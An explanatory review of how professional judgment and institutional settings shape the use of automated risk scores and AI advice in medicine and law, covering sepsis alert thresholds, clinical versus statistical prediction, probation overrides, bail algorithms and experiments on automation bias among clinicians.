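# How Professional Judgment and Institutions Shape the Use of Automated Outputs in Medicine and Law

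## What stands between a tool's output and a decision?

Hospitals, courts and law firms make decisions about individual people, often quickly and on incomplete information, and they increasingly have a machine-generated score, warning or draft text available when they do. The tools discussed here are automated systems or scored instruments whose output informs a decision. They range from a checklist of a few items that a court officer could add up by hand to a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can answer questions and draft documents. The output may be a probability, a risk category, an alert, a ranking, a recommendation or a text. It rarely takes effect by itself. A professional, such as a clinician, judge or lawyer, decides what to do and is accountable for the decision.

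Most of the AI medical products that regulators have authorised read images. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by the end of 2025, 331 of them in that year. Radiology accounted for 77.5% of the authorisations from 2023 to 2025. A typical product marks a suspected bleed on a brain scan, or moves the scan up the radiologist's queue. The count measures supply more than use, since hospitals need not buy authorised devices. Clinicians also work with alerts in the electronic record, which warn of a drug interaction or of a patient who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Software that gives patient-specific alerts, predictions or advice of this kind is called clinical decision support. The newest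 tools are LLM assistants, which clinicians use to think through a diagnosis or to draft notes and letters.

Courts use risk assessment instruments to estimate the chance of events such as reoffending or failure to appear for trial. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite a 2019 estimate that over 60% of the US population lives where courts use such instruments before trial. Well-known examples are the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which informs decisions on release before trial, and COMPAS, a commercial product. Most are simpler than the label "AI" suggests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on criminal risk assessment, report that the PSA score combines nine factors, with weights that appear to be standard regression coefficients rounded to whole numbers. They could find only one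 advanced machine-learning instrument in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

In technology-assisted review, lawyers use a trained classifier to find relevant documents in litigation or an investigation. They label a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, the classifier learns from the labels and ranks the rest, and the legal team reads down the ranking to a cut-off. Lawyers and some judges now also use LLMs to search for authorities, summarise files and draft text.

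### The path of a sepsis alert

Many people influence the Epic Sepsis Model's output before it reaches a patient. Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to hospitals, released the second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites company figures that 731 US hospitals were using it by August 2025.

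The developers of the sepsis model made the first choices when they decided which data it would use (66 features, derived from 900 candidate variables) and what it would predict. In the definition they used, sepsis begins when someone has ordered a body-fluid culture and antibiotics and a score for organ failure has risen. A patient whose infection nobody suspected is therefore counted as not having sepsis. Criminal risk scores have a similar problem because they usually predict rearrest or reconviction, and both depend on what people report and where the police look.

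The model gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis. The hospital sets the threshold, the score at which an alert appears. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity, the share of ill people the tool flags, but reduces specificity, the share of healthy people it does not flag.

Epic suggested a threshold of 25 for initial evaluation. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested that threshold on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area from a period when the model was running but staff did not see its scores. Sensitivity was 62% and specificity 87.6%. Only 14.5% of the flagged patients had sepsis, or about six false alerts for each true one. False alerts outnumbered true ones largely because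 sepsis occurred in only 3.3% of the stays, so even a modest error rate among the remaining patients produced many false alerts.

A hospital cannot simply copy its neighbour's threshold. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37, even though each site had tuned the model to its own past patients. Choosing a threshold also requires judging how bad each kind of error is, so statistics alone cannot settle it. The article *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* gives the example of a clinician who sets a higher threshold for psychiatric referral when a patient has strong social support. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold in courts normative, since no dataset can show whether a 20% or a 45% chance of reoffending should count as high risk.

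Because thresholds vary, researchers often summarise a tool with a measure that does not depend on one, such as the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who has the event receives a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUC does not measure calibration, which is how closely the predicted risks match the actual frequency of the event. Among people to whom a well-calibrated tool assigns a 10% risk, about 10% have the event. Halving every probability from such a tool would leave its AUC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order, but every estimate would be half what it should be. *Beyond AUC*, a guide for cancer clinicians, advises against using a model that has a high AUC but poor calibration and no demonstrated net benefit.

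Once the threshold is set, the hospital also decides who sees the alert, in what form and how often, usually through the team that installs the software. At UC San Diego, the designers of another sepsis tool, COMPOSER, sent its alerts to nurses because an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at once and would see the alert only on opening the right chart (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024, *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*). In a later version, described in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, a score above 0.75 goes straight to the nurse, while for scores between 0.50 and 0.75 an LLM first assesses whether the record supports a diagnosis of sepsis.

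Display settings can make a good prediction much less useful. Tuttle and colleagues found an AUC of 0.86 when they judged each hospital stay by its highest relevant score, the common method. But clinicians see alerts one at a time. When the researchers checked recent scores hour by hour against the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62. When they then simulated muting further alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals allow, it fell to 0.53 because early false alarms had suppressed later true ones. The size of the drop is probably specific to those hospitals and that method, since Wong and colleagues found hour-by-hour values of 0.75 to 0.86 over a four-hour horizon. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a systematic review, found that studies are inconsistent in how they address who receives an alert and what threshold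 prompts escalation, so readers often cannot tell which of these arrangements produced a published result.

At UC San Diego, a nurse and a physician stood between the tool's score and treatment. Nurses could respond to an alert by recording that they would notify a physician immediately, that they suspected no infection, or that treatment or tests were already under way. They chose to notify a physician in about 55% of cases and closed 5.9% of alerts without any response. The physician still had to decide whether to examine the patient and order antibiotics.

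A bail score follows much the same route. Its developer selects the recorded facts and their weights, officials divide the scores into categories such as low, medium and high, and the judge picks from the options the law allows: release, release under supervision, money bail or detention. The score estimates what a defendant might do if released, but not which option would change the outcome. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, stress this gap between risk and benefit, which also exists in medicine, where the patient at highest risk may not be the one whom treatment helps most. They also note that a prediction can affect an outcome only by changing what somebody does.

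Mediation here means everything people and organisations do between a tool's output and a decision that changes the output's effect. It includes the nurse's judgment, the mute button and the threshold. Override is a narrower term for a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. How often overrides occur depends partly on discretion, the freedom that rules leave a professional to decide a case either way. Raji and colleagues mention a state law under which judges must either follow the risk score's recommendation or record a reason for departing from it. The law makes disagreeing with the prediction more work without changing the prediction itself. Some theorists therefore treat the tool, the people, the rules and the tasks as a single sociotechnical system.

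### Three questions about one tool

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi organize their review around three separate questions that someone may be asking when they want to know whether a tool "works." The first, predictive validity, is how closely the tool's predictions match what happens. The second, which they call AI versus human, is how those predictions compare with the ones people make unaided, the subject of an old debate over statistical and expert judgment. The third, AI plus human, is what changes in practice when a person who keeps the final say receives the tool's advice.

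Their notation shows why the answers can differ. The tool predicts from X, the recorded facts, such as age, charges and criminal history. A judge sees both X and U, facts that no database holds, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. The judge is also affected by noise, such as fatigue or a defendant's demeanour, which carries little or no information about the future. U gives the judge an advantage, noise reduces it, and the balance may differ between judges. People and tools also combine the same facts differently, and tools are usually more consistent.

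The decision, D, is a further step. A judge passing sentence may consider deterrence and retribution as well as risk. A prison term for a defendant who is unlikely to reoffend therefore does not prove that the judge predicted badly, because the judge may have predicted correctly and imposed the term for the gravity of the crime. Researchers who treat every such decision as a forecast will mistake some correct predictions for errors.

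A tool can have predictive validity and still predict no better than the judges who use it. Even a tool that predicts better than the judges can fail to improve their decisions if they disregard it or follow it in the wrong cases. But a tool that is less accurate than a clinician on average can still help if it identifies patients the clinician tends to miss.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi liken the sequence to the phases of a drug trial, from basic safety, through comparison with a placebo or current practice, to measured effects on patients. By that standard, most medical tools have not gone beyond the early phases. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device that the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. He could link 34 of the 1,357 to a registered prospective trial, and three to a study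 of outcomes such as death or readmission. Such a search will miss some studies, but it would have to miss hundreds to change this conclusion. Public information about court tools can have a similar gap. Raji and colleagues note that New York City publishes extensive evaluations of its pretrial instrument, but not how judges' release decisions vary with the score.

### A worked example

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. A tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity correctly flags 90 of them and wrongly flags 10% of the 900 healthy patients, which is also 90. Suppose also that clinicians treat 60% of the correctly flagged patients, 30% of the wrongly flagged patients, and nobody else.

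| | If every flag led to treatment | After clinicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients treated | 90 | 54 |
| Ill patients left untreated | 10 | 46 |
| Healthy patients treated | 90 | 27 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 54% |
| Specificity | 90% | 97% |
| Share of treated patients who are ill | 50% | 67% |

The clinicians add information, since they act on true flags twice as often as on false ones. They spare 63 healthy people treatment but leave 36 more ill people untreated, so correct decisions rise from 900 to 927. That exchange is worthwhile only if missing an ill patient does less than 1.75 times the harm of treating a healthy one (63 divided by 36). It may well be worthwhile for a mild condition with a risky treatment, but it would be very hard to defend for sepsis.

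These figures still do not show whether the hospital should have bought the tool, because they leave out what the clinicians would have done without it. If the clinicians would have treated 50 of the ill patients and the same 27 healthy ones, the tool has helped four people. If they would have treated 60 of the ill patients, six people have missed treatment because of the tool, even though its measured sensitivity is still 90%.

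A tool can make things worse through automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. This can include taking the absence of an alert as reassurance, which may be why the ten ill patients whom the tool did not flag received no treatment. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to give an automated output less weight than its accuracy warrants. It might explain why clinicians did not treat some of the 36 ill patients who were flagged but went untreated. Others may have refused treatment, or the treatment may have been too dangerous for them.

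To identify either tendency, an observer has to know who was right when the tool and the professional disagreed, because the definitions depend on how much checking is "enough" and how much weight accuracy "warrants". Counting overrides is not sufficient. Where six of every seven alerts are false, a nurse who dismisses most of them may be giving the tool the weight it deserves. In court, it is often impossible to find out who was right. If a judge detains a defendant rated low risk, nobody can observe whether that person would have come back for trial.

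## When professionals overrule a score, are they right?

In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess of 3,000 people released on parole. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe it as the earliest comparison they know of between professional judgment and a formula. For each person, Burgess counted how many of 21 recorded facts, such as the offence and the number of earlier offences, experts considered favourable or unfavourable, giving every fact the same weight. Three prison psychiatrists also gave their opinions. They predicted success on parole slightly better than the count did, but were much worse at predicting failure and left many cases undecided.

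Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, turned these comparisons into a lasting dispute with his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, a person weighs the facts in their head or discusses them with colleagues. In statistical prediction, also called actuarial or mechanical, a fixed procedure such as an equation or a table turns the facts into a forecast. The methods differ in how they combine facts, not in what kind of facts they use, so an equation can include a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two methods. After one study was later corrected, the statistical method had done at least as well in every case. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl restated the argument in *Science* in 1989 and discussed why professionals resist it.

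The best-known review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average than clinical judgment. Mechanical prediction did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. An earlier summary of the same project, by Grove and Meehl, reported that 64 of 136 studies favoured the formula, 8 favoured the clinician and 64 were roughly tied. A study counted as favouring one side only if the gap in accuracy was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the formula's information and more, and neither experience nor professional training made much difference to the result.

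The evidence shows that clinicians rarely beat a formula, which is often cheaper. Nearly half of the studies were ties, though, so it does not show that clinicians usually predict badly. Much of the evidence on crime and violence is old or weak. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined the systematic reviews that favoured structured risk judgments over unstructured ones, and found that none had directly compared risk assessment tools with unstructured judgment. Two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, 89% had serious methodological limitations, and some treated administrative decisions as predictions. The team's own later review, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025), found 31 studies with direct comparisons, covering 45,673 judgments. The tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and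 general offending better than unstructured judgment did, and the advantage remained after the researchers accounted for risk of bias.

### The broken leg

Both sides of the dispute accept that a person should sometimes overrule a formula. In Meehl's example, a sociologist has an equation that gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor has broken a leg and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to stick with the 84%. The equation leaves out broken legs because they are rare, but rare facts of many kinds may together affect a sizeable group of people.

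Grove and Meehl argue that this example does much less to justify overruling a formula than it seems to. When a clinician and a formula make the same yes-or-no prediction, they are right or wrong together, so any difference in accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If clinicians were usually right in those cases, they would be more accurate overall, but the comparative studies show that they are not.

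That still leaves room for some good overrides, because clinicians and formulas disagree for different reasons. Sometimes the clinician knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. More often, perhaps, the clinician has the same facts but gives them poorer weights, or weighs them differently from one day to the next. Invented figures for 100 predictions show how the two can combine:

| | Cases | Formula right | Clinician right |
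|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician and formula agree | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Clinician knows a rare, decisive fact | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Clinician weighs the same facts differently | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 72 | 68 |

A hospital that let this clinician override freely would get 68 correct predictions, and one that banned overrides would get 72. If the clinician overrode the formula only in the five cases where they learned a rare, decisive fact, the total would be 75. But if a manager talked the clinician out of those five overrides and not the other 15, the total would drop to 65. Grove and Meehl suggest teaching clinicians to override only for clear-cut reasons, with a high threshold, but they knew of no study that had tested the idea.

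When professionals overrule a formula, it is hard for them to tell whether they are correcting a mistake or introducing one. If a formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema but that person is in a hip cast, anyone can see the cast and everyone agrees that it makes the trip unlikely. A parole board that thinks a prisoner has found a steadying relationship may be wrong about both the relationship and its effect on reoffending. People also tend to remember the mistakes they corrected and forget the ones they introduced.

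### Judgment with a fixed list of factors

In structured professional judgment, the assessor follows a standard process but makes the final decision. One of the best-known instruments for this is the HCR-20, which psychiatrists and psychologists use to assess the risk of violence. Its 20 factors fall into three groups: history (such as past violence), current clinical state (such as insight into an illness) and future circumstances (such as where the person will live). The assessor rates whether each factor is present and how relevant it is to this person, then makes a summary judgment of the risk. No cut-off or fixed sum determines that judgment, so a single factor can justify a high rating. With *actuarial* instruments for violence risk, the assessor adds up points and looks up the risk in a table. *A Clinical Feasibility Study of the Forensic Psychiatry and Violence Oxford Tool* cites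 a survey in which 90% of UK medium secure psychiatric units reported using structured professional judgment.

The final judgment does not seem to make these instruments less accurate than actuarial ones, although Meehl's argument, applied unchanged, implies that it should. A training article for forensic psychologists, Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*, summarises a 2011 meta-analysis of 68 studies and a 2012 follow-up covering 24,827 people. Both found the two approaches about equally accurate. Neither approach was very good at identifying dangerous individuals. In the 2012 analysis, only 41% of the people whom violence tools classed as high risk went on to be violent, though 91% of those classed as low risk did not.

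Chevalier (2017) compared assessors' final ratings with the simple sum of the same assessors' item scores to see what their judgment adds. The two differed significantly in predictive accuracy in only 8 of 69 samples. When both went into one statistical model, however, the final rating still added information. Among people with the same total, a higher final rating went with roughly twice the odds of the predicted outcome (odds ratio 1.96). The gain is probably modest in practice because the rating and the total overlap so much, but based on the older literature, one would expect a loss.

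The list may make the difference, because an assessor who has to consider the same 20 factors every time is less likely to forget one or be carried away by another. One reason for caution about all these figures is a 2013 finding, also reported in Palo Alto University's article, that studies by a tool's own designers found its predictive validity to be about twice as high as independent studies did. This was true of both actuarial and structured-judgment tools.

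Assessors may also notice changes that a record of past conduct doesn't show. *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment* (2025), a pilot study using the HCR-20, found that the AI models stressed history and other fixed risk factors and often recommended more intensive management. The human experts gave more attention to recent improvement and the prospects of rehabilitation.

### When officers change a score

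The studies behind Meehl's argument mostly compared a clinician's own prediction with a formula's. A professional who starts from the score might do better by departing from it only for unusual facts that the formula leaves out, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example. Many probation services let officers change the risk category that an instrument produces, which allows a direct test of this idea.

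US federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which converts 15 predictors into a score from 0 to 18 and then into one of four risk categories. Officers can move a person to another category if a supervisor approves. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) examined 259,571 people assessed between 2012 and 2017. Officers overrode the category for 10.6% of them, nearly always to a higher-risk one. For the people whose category changed, the original categories predicted rearrest within two years better (AUC 0.67) than the new ones did (AUC 0.56).

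That drop combines the effects of two different practices. Just under half of the overrides followed a policy on people convicted of sex offences, and officers moved 93% of this group into the highest category. The AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.51, hardly better than chance. This was almost inevitable, because a scale cannot rank people once nearly all of them are in the same category. Discretionary overrides, where officers had to give reasons specific to the case, are much closer to Meehl's broken leg. They lowered the AUC far less, from 0.67 to 0.63, but still did not improve prediction. This may be because some officers counted the same fact twice. The most common reason they gave, in about a quarter of cases, was substance abuse, which the instrument already covers.

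An officer could object that the override worked: the person went into a higher risk category, was supervised more closely and therefore did not reoffend. Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall rearrest rate was 15% under both the old categories and the new ones. This does not answer the objection, because both sets of categories describe the same people, so the overall rate would be the same whether or not supervision worked. Closer supervision could also have raised the rearrest rate by bringing more offences to light. Rearrest for any offence is also an incomplete measure, because an officer may reasonably supervise someone more closely when the feared offence is unlikely but very serious.

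Despite those doubts, the results from other services are similar. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) found 21 studies of eight instruments. In studies that analysed overridden people separately, the AUC fell from 0.674 before the override to 0.593 after it. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) used the records of 40,539 people in Ontario and found that the adjusted categories generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones.

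Excessive caution cannot fully explain why accuracy falls when professionals override a score, even though most overrides raise the risk level. Cohen and colleagues describe a Canadian study of 3,646 people in which assessors lowered the level in 144 cases and raised it in 93, and accuracy among the overridden cases still fell. In an Ohio study of 11,008 young people, the decline was too small to be statistically significant. None of the earlier studies that Cohen and colleagues review reports an improvement.

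A few officers could still override well despite these averages. To find them, researchers need to compare individual decision-makers who see similar cases, and bail courts come closer to allowing that comparison.

### Comparing judges with an algorithm

Court records show only how released defendants behaved, so a judge's bail decisions determine whose behaviour researchers can later observe. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

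Researchers can estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released by assuming they would have acted like released defendants with the same age, charge and record. But the judge may have jailed someone because of a fact that is not in the data, such as a threat made in the courtroom. If judges use such facts well, the people they jail are more dangerous than released defendants with the same records, and the assumption makes an algorithm that would have released them look better than it is. A study of sentencing in Virginia made this assumption and acknowledged it as a limitation.

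The omitted payoff problem arises because judges may want something that the researcher has not measured, such as retribution for a grave crime.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with both problems in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail in New York City. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that Kleinberg's team chose bail because the law allowed these judges to consider only the defendant's risk, which left less room for retribution or deterrence. The team also made use of the fact that courts assigned cases to judges at random and some judges were more lenient than others.

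Suppose 200 defendants are randomly assigned to two judges, 100 to each. The lenient judge releases 90 and the strict judge releases 80. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average, including in ways that no database records. Of those released, 18 of the lenient judge's 90 and 15 of the strict judge's 80 miss court or commit a crime. A researcher then uses an algorithm to pick out the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90. If those ten include six of the 18, jailing all ten would have left 80 people free, of whom 12 missed court or committed a crime, compared with 15 of the strict judge's 80. The researcher doesn't have to guess how any of the 90 would have behaved if released, because the lenient judge released them all and their behaviour is on record.

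The method can test an algorithm's choices of whom else to jail, but not what would happen if it released people whom even the most lenient judges detained. For those defendants, Kleinberg and colleagues simulated outcomes under several assumptions about how much risk the judges saw that was missing from the data.

"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimated that following the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. A city could get part of each reduction, but not both in full. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court. The simulated gains came with smaller racial disparities.

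Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at almost the same rate as those with a risk of 48%. The additional defendants jailed by stricter judges came from across the range of risk, not just from the riskiest. Judges seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. Among high-risk defendants, they were most likely to release those facing a minor charge, and they treated low-risk defendants as dangerous when the charge was serious.

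Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict what a judge would decide, rather than what the defendant would do. Its choices would have reduced crime more than the judges' own. A model like this keeps the judges' usual priorities but loses their departures from them. If judges had mostly made those departures because of decisive facts the model lacked, removing the departures should have made the decisions worse.

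These findings depend on the algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues built theirs from hundreds of thousands of cases, using a machine-learning method more advanced than the short checklists most courts use, and no judge in the study saw its advice. The Public Safety Assessment is already in use, but in a randomised bail trial its cash-bail recommendations misclassified more defendants than judges did unaided.

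### Which judges beat the algorithm?

Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. Judges may disagree about whether it is worse to release a future offender or to jail a harmless person, and a fair test should not count that disagreement as a mistake in predicting risk. Even so, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

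His results favour replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's only where the judges made systematic mistakes. This did better than leaving every decision to the judges. Replacing every decision had mixed results, which depended on how much weight one gives to crime and to detention.

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2025) studied judges who overrode an algorithm's bail recommendations. They compared judges who received cases at random and found a minority who did better than the algorithm. To find out why, they collected details from the case reports that the algorithm had not used, including homelessness, out-of-state addresses, aggravating circumstances and the pretrial officer's recommendation. Adding these details improved a model's predictions of the successful judges' decisions but worsened its predictions of the other judges' decisions. So the successful judges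 seem to have responded to this information consistently.

The more successful judges were significantly less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved a charge of violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which seems like a good reason to fear flight but did little to predict misconduct. The study covered only 62 judges, so this explanation for their different results is tentative. It is still the best evidence here that some professionals can recognize facts that justify overruling a score, while others facing similar cases rely on facts that don't.

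It also suggests that part of the judges' advantage may be temporary, because aggravating circumstances come up often enough for a court to record them and add them to the formula. Grove and Meehl recommended that when clinicians say they have beaten a formula by using a certain fact, researchers should add that fact to the formula and see whether it helps. Once the formula included those circumstances, the judges would keep an advantage only on facts too rare or too hard to record.

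### Aims other than accuracy

Judges can reply that prediction is only part of their job. A sentence may also express how wrong an act was, and a defendant may deserve a hearing from someone who can respond to unforeseen circumstances. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* that people may value individual decisions by a human for moral reasons and for their legitimacy, even where a rule would be more accurate.

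This reply is strong for sentencing but weaker for bail in New York, where the law allowed judges to consider only risk. Kleinberg and colleagues found that their results held up when they allowed for the possibility that judges wanted to spare defendants with jobs or families. A difference in values also can't easily explain the 20% in Rambachan's estimate, because he designed his test to allow for such differences.

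The reply also assumes that judges use their discretion to respond to individuals, and Manchanda and colleagues tested a similar assumption. They studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. After hearing from the prosecution and the defence, the magistrate chose between a personal bond, which releases the defendant without payment upfront, and a secured bond, which requires money. For each magistrate, the researchers searched for small decision trees that reproduced the decisions. These trees are short sequences of yes-or-no questions about matters such as age, earlier warrants and pending cases.

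For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a decision tree at most five questions deep matched at least 85% of decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a similar finding from an earlier British experiment, in 2001, where a rule with only two factors best described the bail decisions of about three quarters of the participants.

The 85% leaves out roughly 18% of cases, which Manchanda and colleagues removed before fitting these trees because none of their good models could predict them. Removing cases that do not fit makes almost any rule look better. They read the files for 100 of the removed cases and traced them all to errors on forms, criminal records from other counties, or details missing from the database, such as how brutal an assault had been. They treat all of these as noise. The form errors are noise, but a magistrate who sets a stricter bond because the victim's injuries were severe is doing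 what defenders of discretion want. The removed cases therefore include some where a broken leg might be found.

In the cases that remained, the magistrates followed different rules. When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. The rules fitted to one pair of magistrates gave opposite answers for 94% of defendants aged 24 or under. A defendant in Houston may well get a decision that follows a rule, but the rule depends on which magistrate is sitting that day. The researchers could not test which magistrates' rules predicted best because they lacked suitable data on later offending.

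## Do clinicians catch AI advice that is wrong?

Courts often never learn whether a score they overruled was right. In a laboratory, researchers can use medical cases with known answers and deliberately attach wrong advice to some of them. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a category in BI-RADS, the standard system for grading findings in breast images. With each mammogram, they saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it in advance. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

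| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release by the society whose journal published the study. The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years of experience but still misjudged more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms.

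It is unclear how much of the drop the suggestions caused, because nobody read the same mammograms without them. Some of the 12 may have been hard to read anyway. The results for correct suggestions are also less reassuring than they look, because the radiologists departed from about one in five of them.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers judged 20 brain scans both with and without an AI tool's markings. On some scans, the tool had marked a harmless structure as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as normal in 19 of 30 readings without the tool, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated them as normal in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the tool. Experience seems to protect against this kind of false alarm,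 though each figure comes from only a few readers.

A tool can also mislead by marking nothing. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an eye-tracking experiment in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed a cancer. The radiologists looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Some probably never noticed the cancer, so they had no reason to doubt the tool.

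### Wrong advice from a language model

LLMs can give a wrong diagnosis along with a plausible argument for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether training helps physicians spot such mistakes. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs that included how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

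Graders marked the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9%, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The recommendations contained errors in only half of the second group's cases, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

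This trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it cannot show that flawed advice is worse than none, or how many of the physicians would have made the same mistakes on their own. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured the second of these in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by an LLM. In some consultations, a diagnostic assistant displayed suggestions during the conversation. In the others, it ran in the background and only the researchers could see its output.

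When the assistant was wrong, doctors gave a diagnosis that matched its suggestions in 55.8% of consultations if they could see the suggestions and 38.8% if they could not. Counting every match as automation bias would therefore have overstated the assistant's influence about threefold. Even the 17-point difference is uncertain, because it was not statistically significant. Overall, the assistant helped doctors, who included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones. One author works for the company that makes the assistant.

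General training had not fully protected physicians in Pakistan from wrong AI advice, so the same team tried giving physicians information about each case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 72 AI-trained physicians. It again used six vignettes with errors in three of the recommendations, which this time came from ChatGPT-5.1. Only the treatment group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and then, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light. The rating was the average of assessments by three LLMs from different model families.

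Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be very small or quite large. The trial cannot separate the effects of the benchmark figure and the traffic light. The researchers also planted the errors themselves. Other LLMs may recognise a planted error more easily than a mistake they would have made too, in which case the light might show green for a wrong diagnosis.

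### A tool that gets worse

In these experiments, wrong advice was mixed with sound advice throughout. A tool can also deteriorate after months of working well, because of a technical fault or a change in the data it receives. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with heart sounds. Its 48 participants in Germany classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, each with a recommendation from an AI tool. The researchers told them that the tool had been 96% accurate in testing, but had edited its recommendations so that it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

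Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten cases to 58% in the last ten. The tool was wrong in all of the last ten cases, and each case had only two possible answers, so participants could be correct only by rejecting its recommendation. They rejected 58% of these wrong recommendations and accepted 42%.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two tests of whether human oversight has succeeded. The first is that a person with a tool does better than the tool alone, and the second, less demanding test is that the person does no worse than they would have done unaided. Participants failed the first test when the tool was working well, scoring 81% to its 90%. They failed the second after the tool deteriorated. From the second set of ten onwards, they were more accurate than the tool but less accurate than participants who had not yet seen its advice.

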